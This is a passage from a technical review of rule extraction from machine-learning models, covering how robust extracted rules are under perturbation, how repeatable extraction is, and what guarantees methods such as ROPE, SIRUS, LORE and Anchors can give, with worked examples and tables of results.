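Studies that use the word "robustness" may not test input changes. In *CFIRE*, Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2025) extracted rules from 700 models, 50 for each of 14 data sets. They call a method robust if it explains equally accurate models equally well. *RCProb* (2026) ranks five ways of turning random forests into rules or a single tree on 23 data sets. Its 12 measures include fidelity, calibration and number of rules, but none uses perturbed inputs.

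The closest successor to the 2021 benchmark is *CORTEX* (2025), which reuses four of its five extractors and its main metrics. It adds an ordinary decision tree and CORTEX, a new extraction method, and reports averages over repeated runs with standard deviations. These are its results for a data set on the layout of printed pages:

| Extractor | Fidelity | Robustness | Standard deviation of robustness |
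|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 1.000 | 0.863 | 0.078 |
| C4.5Rule-PANE | 0.980 | 0.985 | 0.007 |
| CORTEX | 0.979 | 0.873 | 0.069 |
| TREPAN | 0.936 | 0.989 | 0.008 |
| REFNE | 0.343 | 0.709 | 0.029 |
| RxREN | 0.111 | 0.916 | 0.094 |

The ordinary tree matched the model perfectly in every run but was less robust than TREPAN. C4.5Rule-PANE and CORTEX had almost the same fidelity, but noise changed the output of CORTEX's rules about eight times as often, if the score again means the share of unchanged outputs. RxREN again had high robustness and very low fidelity, as it did in 2021. The ordinary tree's robustness typically had a standard deviation of about 0.08 across runs, so it is hard to judge robustness from a single run. The 2021 benchmark reported only one score for each method and data set.

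## Can rules be fitted to stay faithful under perturbation?

Ordinary rule extraction selects rules for how well they agree with the model on the available data, not for whether they would still agree if the data changed. Lakkaraju and colleagues tried to fix this with ROPE (Robust Post hoc Explanations), which looks for the surrogate that agrees best with the model under the allowed change that most reduces that agreement.

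### From the average to the worst case

Let ℓ(g(x), f(x)) be the loss when the surrogate g and the model f answer the same input x, for example 0 if they agree and 1 if they don't. Ordinary extraction chooses the g that minimises

average over x of ℓ(g(x), f(x)).

With this loss, the average is simply the infidelity. Now suppose that the whole population shifts by the same amount δ, for example because every applicant's income rises by 2 thousand. Nobody knows in advance which shift will happen, so the goal becomes to minimise the loss under the worst one:

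max over δ in Δ of [average over x of ℓ(g(x + δ), f(x + δ))],

where Δ is the set of allowed shifts. This maximum can be too hard to compute, so Lakkaraju and colleagues minimise an upper bound on it instead. For any shift δ in Δ and any input x,

ℓ(g(x + δ), f(x + δ)) ≤ max over δ′ in Δ of ℓ(g(x + δ′), f(x + δ′)),

because δ is one of the shifts that the maximum considers. Averaging both sides over x preserves the inequality, and the right-hand side does not depend on δ. The inequality therefore also holds for the shift that makes the left-hand side largest:

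max over δ of [average over x of ℓ(g(x + δ), f(x + δ))] ≤ average over x of [max over δ of ℓ(g(x + δ), f(x + δ))].

ROPE targets the right-hand side, where each input gets its own worst shift. If the loss there is small, it is also small under every shift of the whole population. The reverse is not true, so ROPE may reject rules whose loss would have stayed small under any such shift.

### Which shifts count

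People often ask how a model's answer would change if a few features changed, such as an applicant's debt or gender. Lakkaraju and colleagues therefore want to allow shifts that change at most s₀ features, each by at most δ_max. That set is not convex, since halfway between a change in income and a change in debt lies a change in both, and this makes the search harder. They use a convex set instead:

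|δ₁| + … + |δₙ| ≤ s₀, and |δᵢ| ≤ δ_max for every feature i.

When δ_max is small, this barely limits the number of features that change. With s₀ = 2 and δ_max = 0.1, twenty features can each change by 0.1. Limiting the total to s₀ × δ_max would prevent this.

Some shifts also produce impossible inputs. *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022), which measures the largest deviation between an interpretable model and a reference model, warns that such inputs can make the worst case look worse than it is. In ROPE, they could also reduce the algorithm's agreement on real applicants by making it also fit impossible ones.

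### Choosing the rules

For linear surrogates, ROPE repeatedly finds an approximate worst shift for an input and adjusts the coefficients to reduce the loss there. Rules with hard thresholds don't have the slopes this requires, so for them ROPE draws k random shifts and uses the worst one. This sampled worst case can't exceed the true one and may be much milder. If each shift changes one of 50 features, chosen at random, ten shifts will miss any given feature 82 percent of the time.

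ROPE then selects at most α rules from a pool of candidates to maximise

λ × cover − disagree.

Here, cover is the rule set's coverage, and disagree is the sum, over all rules, of the share of inputs that satisfy a rule's conditions but get a different class from the model. Lakkaraju and colleagues set λ to 5, which favors coverage so strongly that, under the formula as written, a rule that covers a further 1 percent of inputs raises the score even if it is wrong about all of them.

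The robust version changes only the disagreement term. An input x that satisfies a rule's conditions now counts against the rule if the model gives a different class at x + δ for at least one sampled shift δ.

This score is submodular, which means adding a rule to a small rule set helps at least as much as adding it to a larger set that contains the small one. The new rule's disagreement is the same in both cases, but the larger set may already cover some of the inputs that the rule covers. Finding the best rule set is NP-hard, so ROPE uses local search, which adds, removes or swaps rules as long as the score improves enough.

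The search is guaranteed to find a rule set that scores at least about a quarter of the best possible score, but only after a constant is added to keep scores from going negative. With at most 20 rules, a constant of 20 is enough. An empty rule set then scores 20, and no rule set can score more than 25, so even the empty one meets the guarantee.

### An example where the objectives disagree

Suppose a lender's model approves anyone with savings of at least 5 thousand. Of 100 past applicants, 44 have less than 4 thousand, 38 have at least 7 thousand, and there are 6 in each of the three one-thousand bands between. The extraction has two candidate rule sets:

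- A: IF salary account THEN approve. IF no salary account THEN refuse.
- B: IF savings ≥ 6 THEN approve. IF savings < 6 THEN refuse.

Nobody the model refuses has a salary account with the lender, and everyone it approves has one except for three people with savings between 5 and 6 thousand. An allowed change either adds or removes the salary account, or changes savings by up to 1 thousand.

| Disagreements counted | Rule set A | Rule set B |
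|---|---|---|
| Ordinary objective | 3 | 6 |
| Exact worst case for each applicant | 100 | 18 |
| ROPE's objective for rules | 12 | 12 |

A is better under the ordinary objective, with a fidelity of 97 percent against 94 percent for B, but B is better in the exact worst case. Switching the account changes A's answer but not the model's, so that one change can make A wrong about any applicant. B can be wrong only about the 18 applicants with savings between 4 and 7 thousand.

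ROPE's objective for rules does not distinguish between the two rule sets, even if the sampled shifts include all the worst ones. It queries the model at x + δ but checks the rules' conditions only on the unperturbed input x, an approximation that Lakkaraju and colleagues acknowledge. It therefore misses the effect of switching the account. For both rule sets, it counts the 12 applicants whose savings are close enough to 5 thousand for the model's class to change. It would also count 12 for a rule set with the correct threshold of 5, even though that rule set agrees with the model after every allowed change.

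More generally, two rule sets that cover the same training inputs with the same classes always get the same score. In the example of two perfectly correlated features, a rule about the wrong feature therefore scores as well as a rule about the right one. ROPE's linear version avoids this problem because it evaluates the surrogate on the shifted input.

Lakkaraju and colleagues say they use the approximation to keep the score submodular. But if ROPE checked each rule's conditions on the shifted copies, disagreement would still be a sum over rules and the score would still be submodular. In the example, that version would count 109 disagreements for A, 18 for B and none for the correct threshold. A's total includes nine applicants counted twice, because they count against both of its rules.

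### Fidelity in a new population

Lakkaraju and colleagues tested ROPE on three data sets, each with two groups of people. The bail data cover 31,000 defendants in two states, the academic data 19,000 students in two school districts, and the health data 22,000 patients in two Californian counties. They extracted explanations using one group and measured fidelity on both. The main model was a five-layer neural network.

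They fitted ROPE's rules as a single rule set for all inputs and, separately, as several local rule sets, one for each cluster of similar inputs. They compared these with MUSE, an earlier method that fits rule sets for ordinary fidelity, and with global explanations built from a few LIME or SHAP explanations. Each pair of figures in the table gives fidelity on the original group and then on the other group, with the percentage drop in brackets.

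| Method | Bail | Academic | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.79, 0.64 (19%) | 0.68, 0.57 (16%) | 0.81, 0.69 (15%) |
| SHAP | 0.76, 0.66 (13%) | 0.67, 0.59 (12%) | 0.83, 0.68 (18%) |
| MUSE | 0.75, 0.59 (21%) | 0.66, 0.51 (23%) | 0.79, 0.61 (23%) |
| ROPE, one rule set | 0.64, 0.61 (5%) | 0.65, 0.63 (3%) | 0.73, 0.69 (5%) |
| ROPE, several local rule sets | 0.82, 0.77 (6%) | 0.73, 0.71 (3%) | 0.84, 0.78 (7%) |

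The percentage drop in fidelity can make a method look robust when its fidelity was low to begin with. On the bail data, ROPE's single rule set lost 5 percent of its fidelity and LIME lost 19 percent, but LIME was still more faithful in the second state, at 0.64 against 0.61. On the academic data, a single logistic surrogate fitted with ROPE had no drop, because its fidelity was 0.57 in both districts. An online catalogue of explanation metrics from DFKI, a German AI research centre, also treats a smaller drop as a sign of robustness. For choosing an explanation to use in the second state, fidelity in that state is a better guide than the drop.

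On the bail data, the single ROPE rule set was 11 points less faithful than MUSE on the original group and 2 points more faithful on the other. The trade-off was better on the academic data (1 point lower on the original group, 12 higher on the other) and the health data (6 lower, 8 higher). The local rule sets were more faithful than MUSE on both groups in all three data sets, so Lakkaraju and colleagues conclude that robustness need not reduce fidelity.

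It is hard to tell how much of this comes from the worst-case objective, because the experiments did not include local rule sets fitted the same way for ordinary fidelity. The advantage over MUSE could come partly from the clustering. The first figure in each pair was measured on the data used to extract the rules, so some of the drop may be overfitting, which would also show up on new people from the original group.

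Results for boosted trees, random forests and support vector machines were similar. The local rule sets lost 2 to 4 percent of their fidelity, and MUSE lost 14 to 25 percent. In the second state, the single rule set was slightly worse than LIME for random forests, matched it for boosted trees and was clearly better for support vector machines (0.82 against 0.71).

In another experiment, Lakkaraju and colleagues generated artificial data and changed the correlations between features after extraction. ROPE's explanations lost less than 10 percent of their fidelity, while MUSE's lost the most, followed closely by LIME's and SHAP's. The researchers had assigned the labels at random, so the network had no real pattern to learn, and it is unclear how far this result applies to ordinary models.

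### Recovering the model's own rules

Lakkaraju and colleagues tested whether explanations used the same logic as the model by using rule sets as the models. They trained each model on one group, extracted an explanation using the other group's data and counted the rules that appeared in both the model and the explanation. On the bail data, MUSE recovered 4.39 rules on average, ROPE's single rule set 6.23 and its local rule sets 6.25. When the model consisted of several rule sets, the figures were 4.42, 4.78 and 7.09. Counting shared rules gives better evidence of internal fidelity than agreement on predictions does, but the test covers only models that the surrogate could in principle copy exactly.

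They also tested stability by adding noise with a variance of 0.2 to an artificial data set and extracting the explanation again. Across linear and rule-based explanations, ROPE's explanations from before and after the noise was added were 18 to 21 percent more similar than those from LIME, SHAP or MUSE. This tests repeatability, since the noise changed the data for the whole extraction. None of the experiments measured how often a small change to one input changes the rules' prediction but not the model's.

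### A limit for short rules

Even an exact worst-case objective can't make every short rule set robust. In *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove a limit for rule lists, which check their rules in order and use the first one that applies. With yes-or-no features, changing a few features is enough to make a short rule list wrong about many cases.

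If a rule list begins with "IF no job AND no savings THEN refuse", changing two features is enough to get anyone refused. Hsu and colleagues judge the lists against true labels, but the same reasoning applies to surrogates. Suppose a model approves anyone who meets at least six of ten criteria, two of which are having a job and having savings. An applicant who meets all ten and then loses both still meets eight, so the model approves them but the rule list refuses them. A robust surrogate for this model would need rules that depend on more of the criteria, which would mean longer rules or more of them.

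Hsu and colleagues suggest keeping many equally accurate models and switching to another when someone finds a weakness in the current one. Doing the same with extracted rules would mean giving people different rules for a model that has not changed.

### Replacing the jump with a slope

A different remedy is to soften the conditions themselves. A fuzzy condition holds to a degree between 0 and 1 instead of being simply true or false. In the loan example, suppose the degree of "income is high" rises evenly from 0 at an income of 30 to 1 at 70. The degree of "debt is high" rises evenly from 0 at no debt to 1 at 20. Two fuzzy rules use these conditions:

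- IF income is high THEN approve.
- IF debt is high THEN refuse.

The rule that holds to the greater degree decides. The rules therefore approve when

(income − 30)/40 > debt/20,

which is the same as the bank model's own condition, income > 30 + 2 × debt. These two rules match the model exactly, whereas the two ordinary rules had a fidelity of 95 percent. The applicant with a debt of 8 whose income rises from 39 to 41 is now refused both times, as the model requires.

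The fuzzy rules do better here because their boundary can slant, but they still have a boundary. At a debt of 8, "debt is high" holds to a degree of 0.4. "Income is high" reaches the same degree at an income of 46, so the decision changes there from refusal to approval. Ordinary rules can also describe a fuzzy classifier's decisions, because it has to give each input one class in the end. In *Crisp complexity of fuzzy classifiers*, Fernandez-Peralta, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2025) show how to construct ordinary rules with exactly the same decision boundaries as a given fuzzy rule set. Ten fuzzy rules could need up to 5,120 ordinary ones, though the number is usually much lower. Some conditions in the ordinary rules compare two degrees instead of stating a threshold.

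Fuzzy rules can change their output at the wrong inputs, just as ordinary rules can, if the slope is in the wrong place. Suppose "income is high" ran from 20 to 60 instead of 30 to 70. Every threshold would then be 10 too low, and fidelity would fall to 90 percent. The wording of the rules would be the same, so a reader would need to see the slopes to notice the difference.

*Fuzzy Rule-Based Explanations for Tabular Black-Box Classifiers* (Tekin, 2026) compared fuzzy rules with ordinary decision-tree surrogates for four families of models. On 12 classification data sets, average fidelity was 88.9 percent for the fuzzy rules and 90.0 percent for the trees. When Tekin added noise of 1 percent of each feature's standard deviation, the fuzzy rules' predictions stayed the same 98.6 percent of the time and the trees' predictions 99.4 percent.

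Tekin treats the two methods as equally stable because the difference between them is well within 5 percentage points and not statistically significant. But 5 points is a wide margin when the fuzzy rules changed their prediction only 1.4 percent of the time and the trees 0.6 percent. Some of these changes may have been correct, because the test did not check whether the model's class had changed too. Still, the results show no sign that fuzzy conditions reduce flips, and the fuzzy rule sets were much larger, averaging 176 rules against 17 for the trees.

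Aghaeipoor, Sabokrou and Fernández (2023), in *Fuzzy Rule-Based Explainer Systems for Deep Neural Networks*, report a more favourable result. On an artificial problem with ten features, they fed deliberately altered inputs to a network and to the fuzzy rules extracted from it, and the rules lost less accuracy than the network. But an attack that follows a network's gradients targets that network's weaknesses, so the rules may have done better because no attack targeted them.

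Soft decision trees use the same idea. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) explains that an input follows several paths at once, each with its own probability. Crossing a threshold near the root changes these probabilities only slightly, instead of switching the input to another branch. *Trustworthy Tree-based Machine Learning by MoS2 Flash-based Analog CAM* (2025) found soft trees more robust than ordinary ones to attacks and to threshold errors caused by imprecise storage on a chip. However, these trees were trained to classify handwritten digits, not to act as surrogates. A person reading a soft tree also has to follow many paths to explain one prediction.

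Soft conditions are more useful if the explanation includes the degree to which each rule holds as well as the class. At an income of 45.9 and a debt of 8, the bank's fuzzy rules hold to degrees of 0.3975 and 0.4, so the applicant can see that the decision was close. Tekin measured how evenly the active rules were split between classes and found that this tended to rise with the model's uncertainty, with an average rank correlation of 0.42. This measure was much worse than the model's own probabilities at finding the model's mistakes, scoring 0.586 against 0.766 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

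### Other approaches since 2025

Recent methods have mostly tried to improve robustness without fitting rules to worst-case agreement. *ABLE* (Lei, Kacker and Kuhn, 2025) takes the approach closest to ROPE's. It adds noise to an input to generate neighbours, then searches for a minimal change that moves each neighbour across the model's boundary. A second search moves the resulting point back across, giving a pair of points on opposite sides. *ABLE* then fits a simple local model using these pairs. This concentrates the data where a misplaced boundary would cause flips, but it does not minimise the worst disagreement within a stated distance.

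*NeuroRule* (2026) evolves rule sets to imitate neural networks and tests them on data unlike the training data. On that data, the rules were more accurate than the networks. This is useful for anyone who wants to replace the network, but the extra accuracy comes from predictions that differ from the network's, which lowers fidelity.

*Robust Surrogate Modeling for Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2025) fits a surrogate to handle distribution shift and checks that it still agrees with the original model. But the surrogate is another neural network, so it doesn't give the reader any rules.

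Rule extraction could also adapt algorithms that train decision trees to resist worst-case input changes. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) examines the efficiency of these algorithms. They usually assume that a small change to an input does not change its correct class. An extractor would not need this assumption, because it can query the model for its prediction on the changed input.

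Smith and Zaiane (2026), in *Enhancing Stability in Rule-Based Post-Hoc Explanations*, change the samples rather than the objective. Their local method generates perturbed inputs that preserve the correlations between features, and it balances the classes in the data used to generate them. On seven data sets and two kinds of model, this made the rules much more stable when the data used to generate the samples changed.

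## Why does repeating an extraction give different rules, and what makes it repeatable?

Two extractions from the same model can return different rules because most methods fit the rules to randomly drawn inputs or to whichever records happen to be available. In Burger's census experiment, redrawing the random sample alone changed the most important feature in 8 percent of explanations. Fixing the random seed makes reruns identical, but a different seed may still give a different explanation.

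### Near-tied splits

An ordinary tree learner is greedy. At each node, it tries every available condition, keeps the one that best separates the classes, and repeats this in each of the two resulting groups. It never reconsiders an earlier choice.

A common score for a split is its Gini gain. The Gini impurity of a group is 1 minus the sum of its squared class shares, so it is 0 if everyone in it has the same class and 0.5 for an even mix of two classes. The gain is how much the average impurity falls after the split, with each group weighted by its size.

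Suppose the best income split has a true gain of 0.120 and the best savings split has a true gain of 0.118. The learner has to estimate both from n samples. If the estimated difference has a standard error of 0.1/√n, the savings split wins with probability

Φ(−0.002 / (0.1/√n)) = Φ(−√n/50),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

| Samples at the node | Wrong split wins | Two runs choose different splits |
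|---|---|---|
| 500 | 33% | 44% |
| 2,500 | 16% | 27% |
| 10,000 | 2.3% | 4.4% |
| 40,000 | 0.003% | 0.006% |

A different split at the root affects the whole tree, because every rule includes the root's condition and the learner chooses all later splits within the groups the root created. For example, people with high incomes tend to have high savings, so the best savings threshold among high earners may differ from the best one overall. Two runs with different roots may therefore produce no rules in common, even if their predictions are nearly the same.

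Small differences in a threshold can have the same effect. *Distillation Decision Tree* (Lu and Lee, 2022) explains that random variation in one threshold changes which inputs reach the nodes below, and that this effect can grow until a deeper node splits on a different feature. Deeper nodes also have fewer samples. If a tree has 10,000 samples at the root and splits evenly, each node two levels down has about 2,500, and the same near-tie is decided wrongly 16 percent of the time at that level.

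Fidelity hardly changes when repeated extractions give different rules, because nearly tied splits are nearly equally good. Herbinger and colleagues ran 100 simulations with surrogate trees that have a linear formula in each leaf. In one setting, a boosted-tree model predicted an outcome that depended on the product of two numerical features. One algorithm's trees accounted for an average of 99.1 percent of the variation in the model's outputs, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, but their number of leaves ranged from 8 to 17. Splits can only approximate a smooth interaction in steps, and many sets of steps do this about equally well. When the outcome instead followed a separate linear formula in each of four groups, the same algorithm produced four leaves every time.

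### Querying the model until the split is settled

An extractor can easily get 10,000 more labeled cases because the model will label any input, while someone who learns a tree from patient records can't easily get that many more diagnoses. But in the example above, TREPAN's minimum of 1,000 cases per split would still give the wrong split 26 percent of the time.

Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018), in *Approximation Trees*, let the sample size depend on how close the contest is. At each node, their algorithm tests whether a rerun would choose the same split. The rerun would have sampling noise of its own, so the standard error is √2 times as large as before. With the example's numbers, the leading split passes the test against a rival if

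observed gap > z × √2 × 0.1/√n,

where z is 1.28 for a 10 percent risk that the rerun prefers the rival. If the observed gap is 0.002, n must be at least about 8,200. With several rivals, the algorithm adds up the risks, so fifty rivals with a risk of 0.2 percent each would use up the whole 10 percent. This is cautious, because it ignores the correlations between candidates.

If the total risk is too high, the algorithm estimates how many samples would be enough, draws them and tests again. A gap ten times smaller needs a hundred times as many samples, or about 820,000 in the example. Zhou and colleagues therefore cap the number of samples per node, and the algorithm accepts whichever split is ahead when it reaches the cap.

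In one test, a five-level tree was extracted 100 times from the same random forest, which had been trained on 1,000 simulated records. With a cap of a million samples per node, all 100 trees had the same structure. Lower caps made the trees much less repeatable. But the trees agreed with the forest about 95 percent of the time on average, and raising the cap did not significantly change that figure.

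Repeatable extraction was harder on real data, where the task was to shorten an 88-question screening tool for severe depression, using a forest trained on 836 people's answers. With a cap of 500,000 samples per split, 86 of 100 extractions gave the same tree, so two runs picked at random would match about three-quarters of the time. With that tree, a person answers at most five questions, and agreement stayed at about 90 percent. Zhou and colleagues think the best splits were hard to tell apart because there were so many possible splits, and they suggest starting from a shorter list of candidates.

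### Repeating each split

Lu and Lee choose each split by vote. At each node, their algorithm draws a fresh set of samples and finds the best split about 100 times, then keeps the feature chosen most often and that feature's most common threshold. In the example, a single split based on 2,500 samples is wrong 16 percent of the time, but the majority vote of 100 such splits is almost never wrong.

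Fitting one split to all 250,000 samples would be just as reliable, but voting also measures how stable each split is. In Lu and Lee's simulation, eight of the nine splits that people were meant to read used the same feature in every repetition, and the ninth did so in 97 percent of them. Because the repetitions are slow, Lu and Lee use them only for the splits that people will read, and they grow the rest of the tree in the ordinary way.

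They also prove that if there is a single best threshold and the samples are uniform, the estimated threshold approaches the best one as the sample grows. They put the error at about 1/n for n samples, which gives a 95 percent interval of ±0.15 for a feature ranging from 0 to 100 and 1,000 samples. This looks too optimistic for many models, because the proof weights each sample by its distance from the previous one, while ordinary tree learners count all samples equally. For example, if the model's output equals the feature, the best threshold is 50, and the usual squared-error split on 1,000 samples has a standard error of about 0.9. Halving that error takes four times as many samples.

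### Exact ties and the choice of samples

When two splits are exactly tied, reruns keep switching between them however large the sample is. Lu and Lee call this split oscillation. Two features that always have equal values cause it, even if the model uses only one of them.

Whether the tie between the two features lasts depends on how the extractor draws its inputs. An extractor that used only the original records could never break the tie, because the two features match exactly in those records. Zhou and colleagues create new inputs by adding normal noise to real records. If the noise in the two features is independent, their values no longer match exactly, and with enough samples the extractor will consistently select the feature that the model uses. With very little noise, the values differ only slightly, so this takes many samples.

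Adding noise therefore helps here, but the user has to choose how much to add, and a different amount may give a different tree. Sampling uniformly can also produce branches that match no real records. Lu and Lee found two such branches in a tree they extracted from a support vector machine trained on 506 records of Boston house prices, and left them out of the explanation. Smith and Zaiane's 2026 method changes the sampling to preserve the correlations between features.

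These procedures make the extraction repeatable for one fixed model. Retraining the model could still change the rules, and Zhou and colleagues leave that question open. For random forests, they offer a partial safeguard, a test of whether the forest's outputs within a leaf vary by more than its sampling error. They tried it on 500 simulated data sets in which the true pattern needed only one split. That split passed the test in all but three data sets, and no other split ever passed.

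Different kinds of model can also give different rules for the same data. In Lu and Lee's trees for Boston house prices, the three most important features included air pollution for a random forest but crime for a support vector machine. Each tree explains only its own model, so a client who receives a price from the forest needs the tree extracted from the forest. Lu and Lee suggest instead that a property consultant could choose whichever explanation suits the client's concerns.

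### SIRUS: keeping the rules that recur

SIRUS (Stable and Interpretable Rule Set; Bénard, Biau and colleagues, 2019) counts whole rules instead of repeating individual splits. It first limits the thresholds for each numerical feature to the nine values that divide its data into ten equal groups. It then grows thousands of trees, each from a random subsample of the data, with a random choice of features at every split. Every node in every tree becomes a rule, and SIRUS keeps those that appear in more than a chosen share of the trees. Finally, it removes redundant rules and averages the outputs of the rest.

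On data about the Titanic's passengers, the extraction method returned seven rules. One gives men a 19 percent chance of survival and everyone else 74 percent. Each rule gives an output whether or not its conditions hold, so the prediction for a passenger is the average of the seven outputs.

Without the limit on thresholds, two runs on independent samples of continuous features would share no rules, because they would never choose exactly the same threshold. SIRUS identifies a threshold by its position in the data, so "below the fourth income boundary" is the same rule in both runs even if the boundary moves from 39.8 to 40.3.

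A rule's frequency can still fall close to the cut-off for keeping it. Suppose SIRUS keeps rules that appear in more than 4 percent of trees, and a rule's true frequency is 4.5 percent. The rule would miss the cut-off about 34 percent of the time with 500 trees, but only about 5 percent of the time with 5,000. SIRUS therefore adds trees until two runs on the same data would share about 95 percent of their rules, which typically takes ten times as many trees as an ordinary forest. Bénard and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the probability that independent samples give the same list of rules approaches 1 as the samples grow, unless a rule's true frequency exactly equals the cut-off.

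Stability here is the average Dice–Sørensen overlap between the rule sets from runs that each left out a different tenth of the data. SIRUS returned 22 rules with a stability of 0.66 on German credit data, and 16 rules with a stability of 0.83 on heart-disease data. An ordinary decision tree had a stability of 0.46 on the credit data and 0.30 on the heart data. SIRUS also predicted better than the tree on both data sets, and as well as a random forest on the heart data.

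The limited thresholds alone don't explain the difference, because Bénard and colleagues applied the same limits to the other methods when comparing stability. However, any two runs shared about 89 percent of their training records, so stability between independent samples could be lower. The ordinary tree was also more stable than SIRUS on 4 of the 19 data sets, but it averaged only two to four rules there, and such short rule sets have few ways to differ between runs.

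Frequent rules tend to be short too. *Interpretable Random Forests via Rule Extraction* (Bénard, Biau and colleagues, 2020) used a version of SIRUS for numerical predictions and found that the best cut-offs mostly select rules with one or two conditions, since rules with more conditions are more sensitive to changes in the data. In Los Angeles ozone data, a rule checking only whether the temperature is below 65°F appeared in 29 percent of trees, while the most frequent rule with two conditions appeared in 6.3 percent.

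### What SIRUS would need to explain another model

SIRUS learns from true labels, so its published scores do not show how well it would work as a surrogate. To explain an arbitrary model, it would have to learn from that model's predictions, and the user would have to choose its settings for fidelity instead of accuracy. This applies even to a random forest, because SIRUS grows its own trees and does not read rules from existing ones. The user could also reduce the differences between runs by generating and labeling many more inputs, but would again have to decide how to draw those inputs.

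Limiting the thresholds can also reduce fidelity. Suppose a model approves everyone with an income above 45, and incomes range evenly from 0 to 100. SIRUS could split at 40 or 50 but not at 45. Either threshold gives a fidelity of 95 percent, and their Gini gains differ by less than 0.002. A learner that could use any threshold would find the one at 45, so the limit creates this near-tie. A finer set of thresholds would improve fidelity but add more candidates that are hard to tell apart.

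### Combining several neighbourhoods for a local rule

Local methods draw new samples for every input, so chance affects each explanation separately. The original version of LORE, described in *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems*, generates one set of artificial inputs similar to the input being explained and fits a decision tree to the model's predictions for them. The rule is the path that the explained input follows through the tree.

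*Stable and Actionable Explanations of Black-box Models* (Guidotti et al., 2022) revised LORE to use five sets of examples, called neighbourhoods. A genetic algorithm produces each neighbourhood by repeatedly mixing and altering copies of the input and keeping the results that stay close to it. The algorithm searches separately for examples that the model puts in the same class as the input and examples that it puts in a different class. LORE then fits a tree to each neighbourhood, merges the five trees into one, and takes the rule from the merged tree.

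Guidotti and colleagues also tested a variant that fits a final tree instead of merging the five trees. Each of the five trees relabels its own neighbourhood, and the variant fits the final tree to all the relabelled inputs. The table gives averages over their data sets and four kinds of model.

| Measure | Original LORE | Revised LORE | Variant without merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instability between runs on the same input | 0.259 | 0.107 | 0.107 |
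| Instability between neighbouring inputs | 0.123 | 0.073 | 0.083 |
| Fidelity | 0.996 | 0.992 | 0.999 |
| Coverage of the rule | 0.492 | 0.742 | 0.485 |
| Precision of the rule | 0.993 | 0.772 | 0.998 |

To measure instability between runs, they explained each input five times and took the largest difference in features between any two of the rules. A rule would count as unchanged if only its threshold moved. Anchors scored 0.651 on this measure, which fits Amoukou and Brunel's finding that the method often returns different rules for an unchanged input.

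The merged and unmerged versions were equally repeatable, so the improvement over the original probably comes from using several neighbourhoods. Merging made rules slightly more similar between neighbouring inputs and reduced their average length from 5.1 to 4.0 conditions. Both versions are slow, with the revised LORE taking about 316 seconds per explanation on average and the variant taking 285.

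Merging also appears to lower the rules' precision from 0.998 to 0.772, but the lower figure is doubtful. The rule is a path in the merged tree, so whenever the rule is wrong about an input it covers, the tree is wrong too. With average coverage of 0.742 and precision of 0.772, the rule would be wrong about roughly 17 percent of the neighbourhood, whereas the tree's fidelity of 0.992 allows errors on less than 1 percent. Guidotti and colleagues' appendix also reports much higher precision for the revised method, between 0.96 and 1.00 on three of the data sets. This doubt does not affect the precision of 0.998 for the variant without merging, which was equally repeatable.

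### Repeatable rules can still be wrong

Larger samples and more votes reduce the differences between runs, but they do not correct an error that all the runs share. For the model that approves incomes above 45, an extractor limited to thresholds of 40 and 50 will settle on 50 if it has enough samples, because that split has the slightly higher gain. From then on, it returns the same rule every time:

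IF income > 50 THEN approve, ELSE refuse.

This rule is perfectly repeatable, but it refuses everyone with an income between 45 and 50, all of whom the model approves. It is also fragile. If an applicant's income rises from 49 to 51, the rule's decision changes from refusal to approval, although the model approves the applicant both times. Repeating the extraction would not reveal the mistake, but checking the model's decision for an applicant with an income of 48 would.

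## What guarantees can a rule carry?

Checking the model's decision at one income shows whether a rule is right at that income, but a guarantee also covers inputs nobody has checked. Random sampling can show that a rule is right about most inputs from a population, and a proof can show that it is right about every input in a region. Proofs are stronger but usually take much more computation.

Fidelity is easy to estimate by sampling because the model can label any number of inputs. Suppose a bank draws 300 applicants at random and the rules agree with the model on all of them. If fidelity were 99 percent or lower, this would happen at most 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent, of the time. The bank can therefore be 95 percent confident that fidelity is above 99 percent for that population. But this guarantee applies only to the average, so any remaining disagreements could all fall on similar applicants.

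### Anchors

Anchors gives this kind of guarantee for a single rule. It judges the rule on altered copies z of the explained input x. In the notation of *MAnchors*,

precision = P(f(z) = f(x), given that z satisfies the rule)

coverage = P(z satisfies the rule).

The user chooses a precision threshold τ and an error probability δ. Anchors then looks for the rule with the highest coverage among those for which

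P(precision ≥ τ) ≥ 1 − δ.

With τ = 0.95 and δ = 0.05, the precision threshold and the confidence level are both 95 percent. At that threshold, the model can give another class to up to 5 percent of the copies that satisfy the rule. The confidence level accounts for the chance that Anchors overestimates a rule's precision because of an unlucky sample. A bank that explains 1,000 decisions this way should expect up to 50 rules whose true precision is below the threshold.

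The search starts with an empty rule, which every input satisfies, and adds one condition at a time until a candidate passes. Most of the computation is sampling. Showing that a rule with a true precision of 96 percent is above 95 percent takes well over 1,000 samples, and Anchors has to compare many candidates. According to *MAnchors*, explaining one input can take several hours in some settings. The paper's method starts from rules found for similar inputs, which sped up explanations of the language model Llama 3 by a factor of 8.7.

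Even a rule that passes can be unreliable around the input it explains. Suppose Anchors explains an approval by the bank's model, which requires an income above 30 + 2 × debt, with this rule:

IF income > 60 THEN approve.

If the altered copies have incomes spread evenly from 0 to 100 and debts from 0 to 20, the rule's precision is 96.9 percent. All the exceptions have incomes between 60 and 70 and debts between 15 and 20. For an applicant with an income of 67 and a debt of 18, every exception is within 7 thousand on both features, and the model refuses 37.5 percent of applicants who differ from this one by at most 2 thousand on each feature. The rule has the same precision for an applicant with an income of 90 and a debt of 5, but the nearest exception is 20 thousand away.

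Drawing the copies closer to the applicant would expose the exceptions. The guarantee would then apply only to that smaller neighbourhood.

### Anchors that contradict each other

Each anchor's guarantee applies to that rule alone, so anchors for different inputs need not be consistent. Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025), in *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, repeated the experiments from the original Anchors paper on income, reoffending and loan data, with four kinds of model. They generated anchors for all the validation inputs, then used a logic solver to check whether any input could satisfy two anchors that predict different classes.

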